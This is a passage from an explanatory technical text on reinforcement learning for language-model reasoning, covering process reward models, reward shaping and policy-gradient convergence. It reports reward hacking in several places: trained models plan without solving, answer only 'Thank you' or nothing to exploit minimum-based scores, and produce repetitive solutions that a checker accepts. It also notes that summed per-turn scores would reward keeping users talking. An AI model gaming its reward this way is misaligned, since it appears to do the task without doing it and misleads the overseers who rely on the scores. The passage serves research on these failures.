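They trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, whose average score on five benchmarks was 39.5 before training. When they summed the process rewards, training collapsed at step 25, even with added rewards for correct answers, and the average was about 30 by step 80. The process reward model gave high scores to steps that planned a solution and low scores to faulty calculations, so the mathematics model learned to plan without solving anything. When they used the minimum process reward instead of the sum, the average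 rose to 49.3 with process rewards alone, compared with 48.3 with rewards for correct answers alone. It reached 53.3 when they also checked the final answers to a tenth of the problems.

But the minimum has the opposite bias. An extra reasoning step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so short answers have an advantage. With process rewards alone, the model began to exploit the scores at training step 270, writing only "Thank you" or nothing at all. The process reward model gave these answers high scores because it judges each step without seeing whether anything follows. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that used only process rewards, and checking some final answers reduced the problem.

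Repetition can return even when a checker verifies the answers. In another run, which doubled the weight of the process rewards, the model produced long, repetitive solutions at step 361 that the checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed by step 365. Giving such solutions a reward of 0 didn't help much, because the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

*Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) uses a program to estimate how often solutions continued from each point turn out correct, and rewards each step by the change in that rate. This amounts to shaping with an estimated value as the potential, so steps that make no progress earn nothing. Most steps leave the rate unchanged, which gives the model little to learn from, so the method passes part of a later change back to the steps shortly before it. These extra rewards no longer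 cancel, so in principle a few filler steps just before a step that raises the rate could earn part of its reward.

A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), still lists clipping and score differences as remedies for repetition.

### What policy gradients change

Most of this training uses policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly to increase the return and don't need to solve the Bellman optimality equation. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) gives the first proof that these methods converge in undiscounted problems without a fixed horizon. The proof applies when the positive rewards and the negative rewards each have a finite expected sum under every policy. Language models meet this condition if they receive a single reward at the end.

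Lee and Ryu first describe two difficulties, one for each version of the two-room example. When leaving earns −1, staying forever is worth 0, but a policy with even a tiny chance of leaving is worth −1, because it leaves eventually. The return therefore jumps at the optimal policy, and following the gradient can't lead to it. When leaving earns +1, the difficulty is the familiar tie between staying and leaving.

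Their solution is to consider only policies that give every action a nonzero probability, as language models do. The states that the agent keeps revisiting forever are then the same for all such policies. The expected reward in those states must be zero, for much the same reason as in a trap. If the program sets their values to zero, every other state has exactly one value under a given policy.

Lee and Ryu prove that when the policy is a table of probabilities and the gradients are exact, natural policy gradient converges to the best return that such policies can approach. If no reward is negative, this is V*. In the two rooms with an exit reward of −1, it is V̂ = −1, although V* is 0. With an exit reward of +1, every policy that has some chance of leaving earns 1. False values can't trap the agent, but it has no incentive to leave sooner, because a policy that leaves on 1 in 1,000 visits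 to A earns as much as one that leaves at once. A length limit adds that incentive, since slow runs may end without the reward.

The experiments cover two small grid worlds with no negative rewards, and Lee and Ryu leave function approximation for future work. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) extends their approach to average reward.

None of this protects a model from errors in its reward. The runs that collapsed in Gao and colleagues' and Cheng and colleagues' experiments also used policy gradients. If a process reward model gives positive scores to useless steps, the condition that reward sums are finite fails unless answer length is limited. Even with a limit, the gradient favors longer, emptier answers.

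According to Knox and colleagues, training from human preferences treats each response in a conversation as a separate one-step task, which amounts to setting γ = 0 between turns. They suggest this works because people's preferences reflect regret, so the fitted function is an advantage function and the model only needs to choose the response with the highest value. If a designer instead added up the fitted scores over many turns, the hidden constant would matter again, and a positive average score per turn would reward the model for keeping the user talking.
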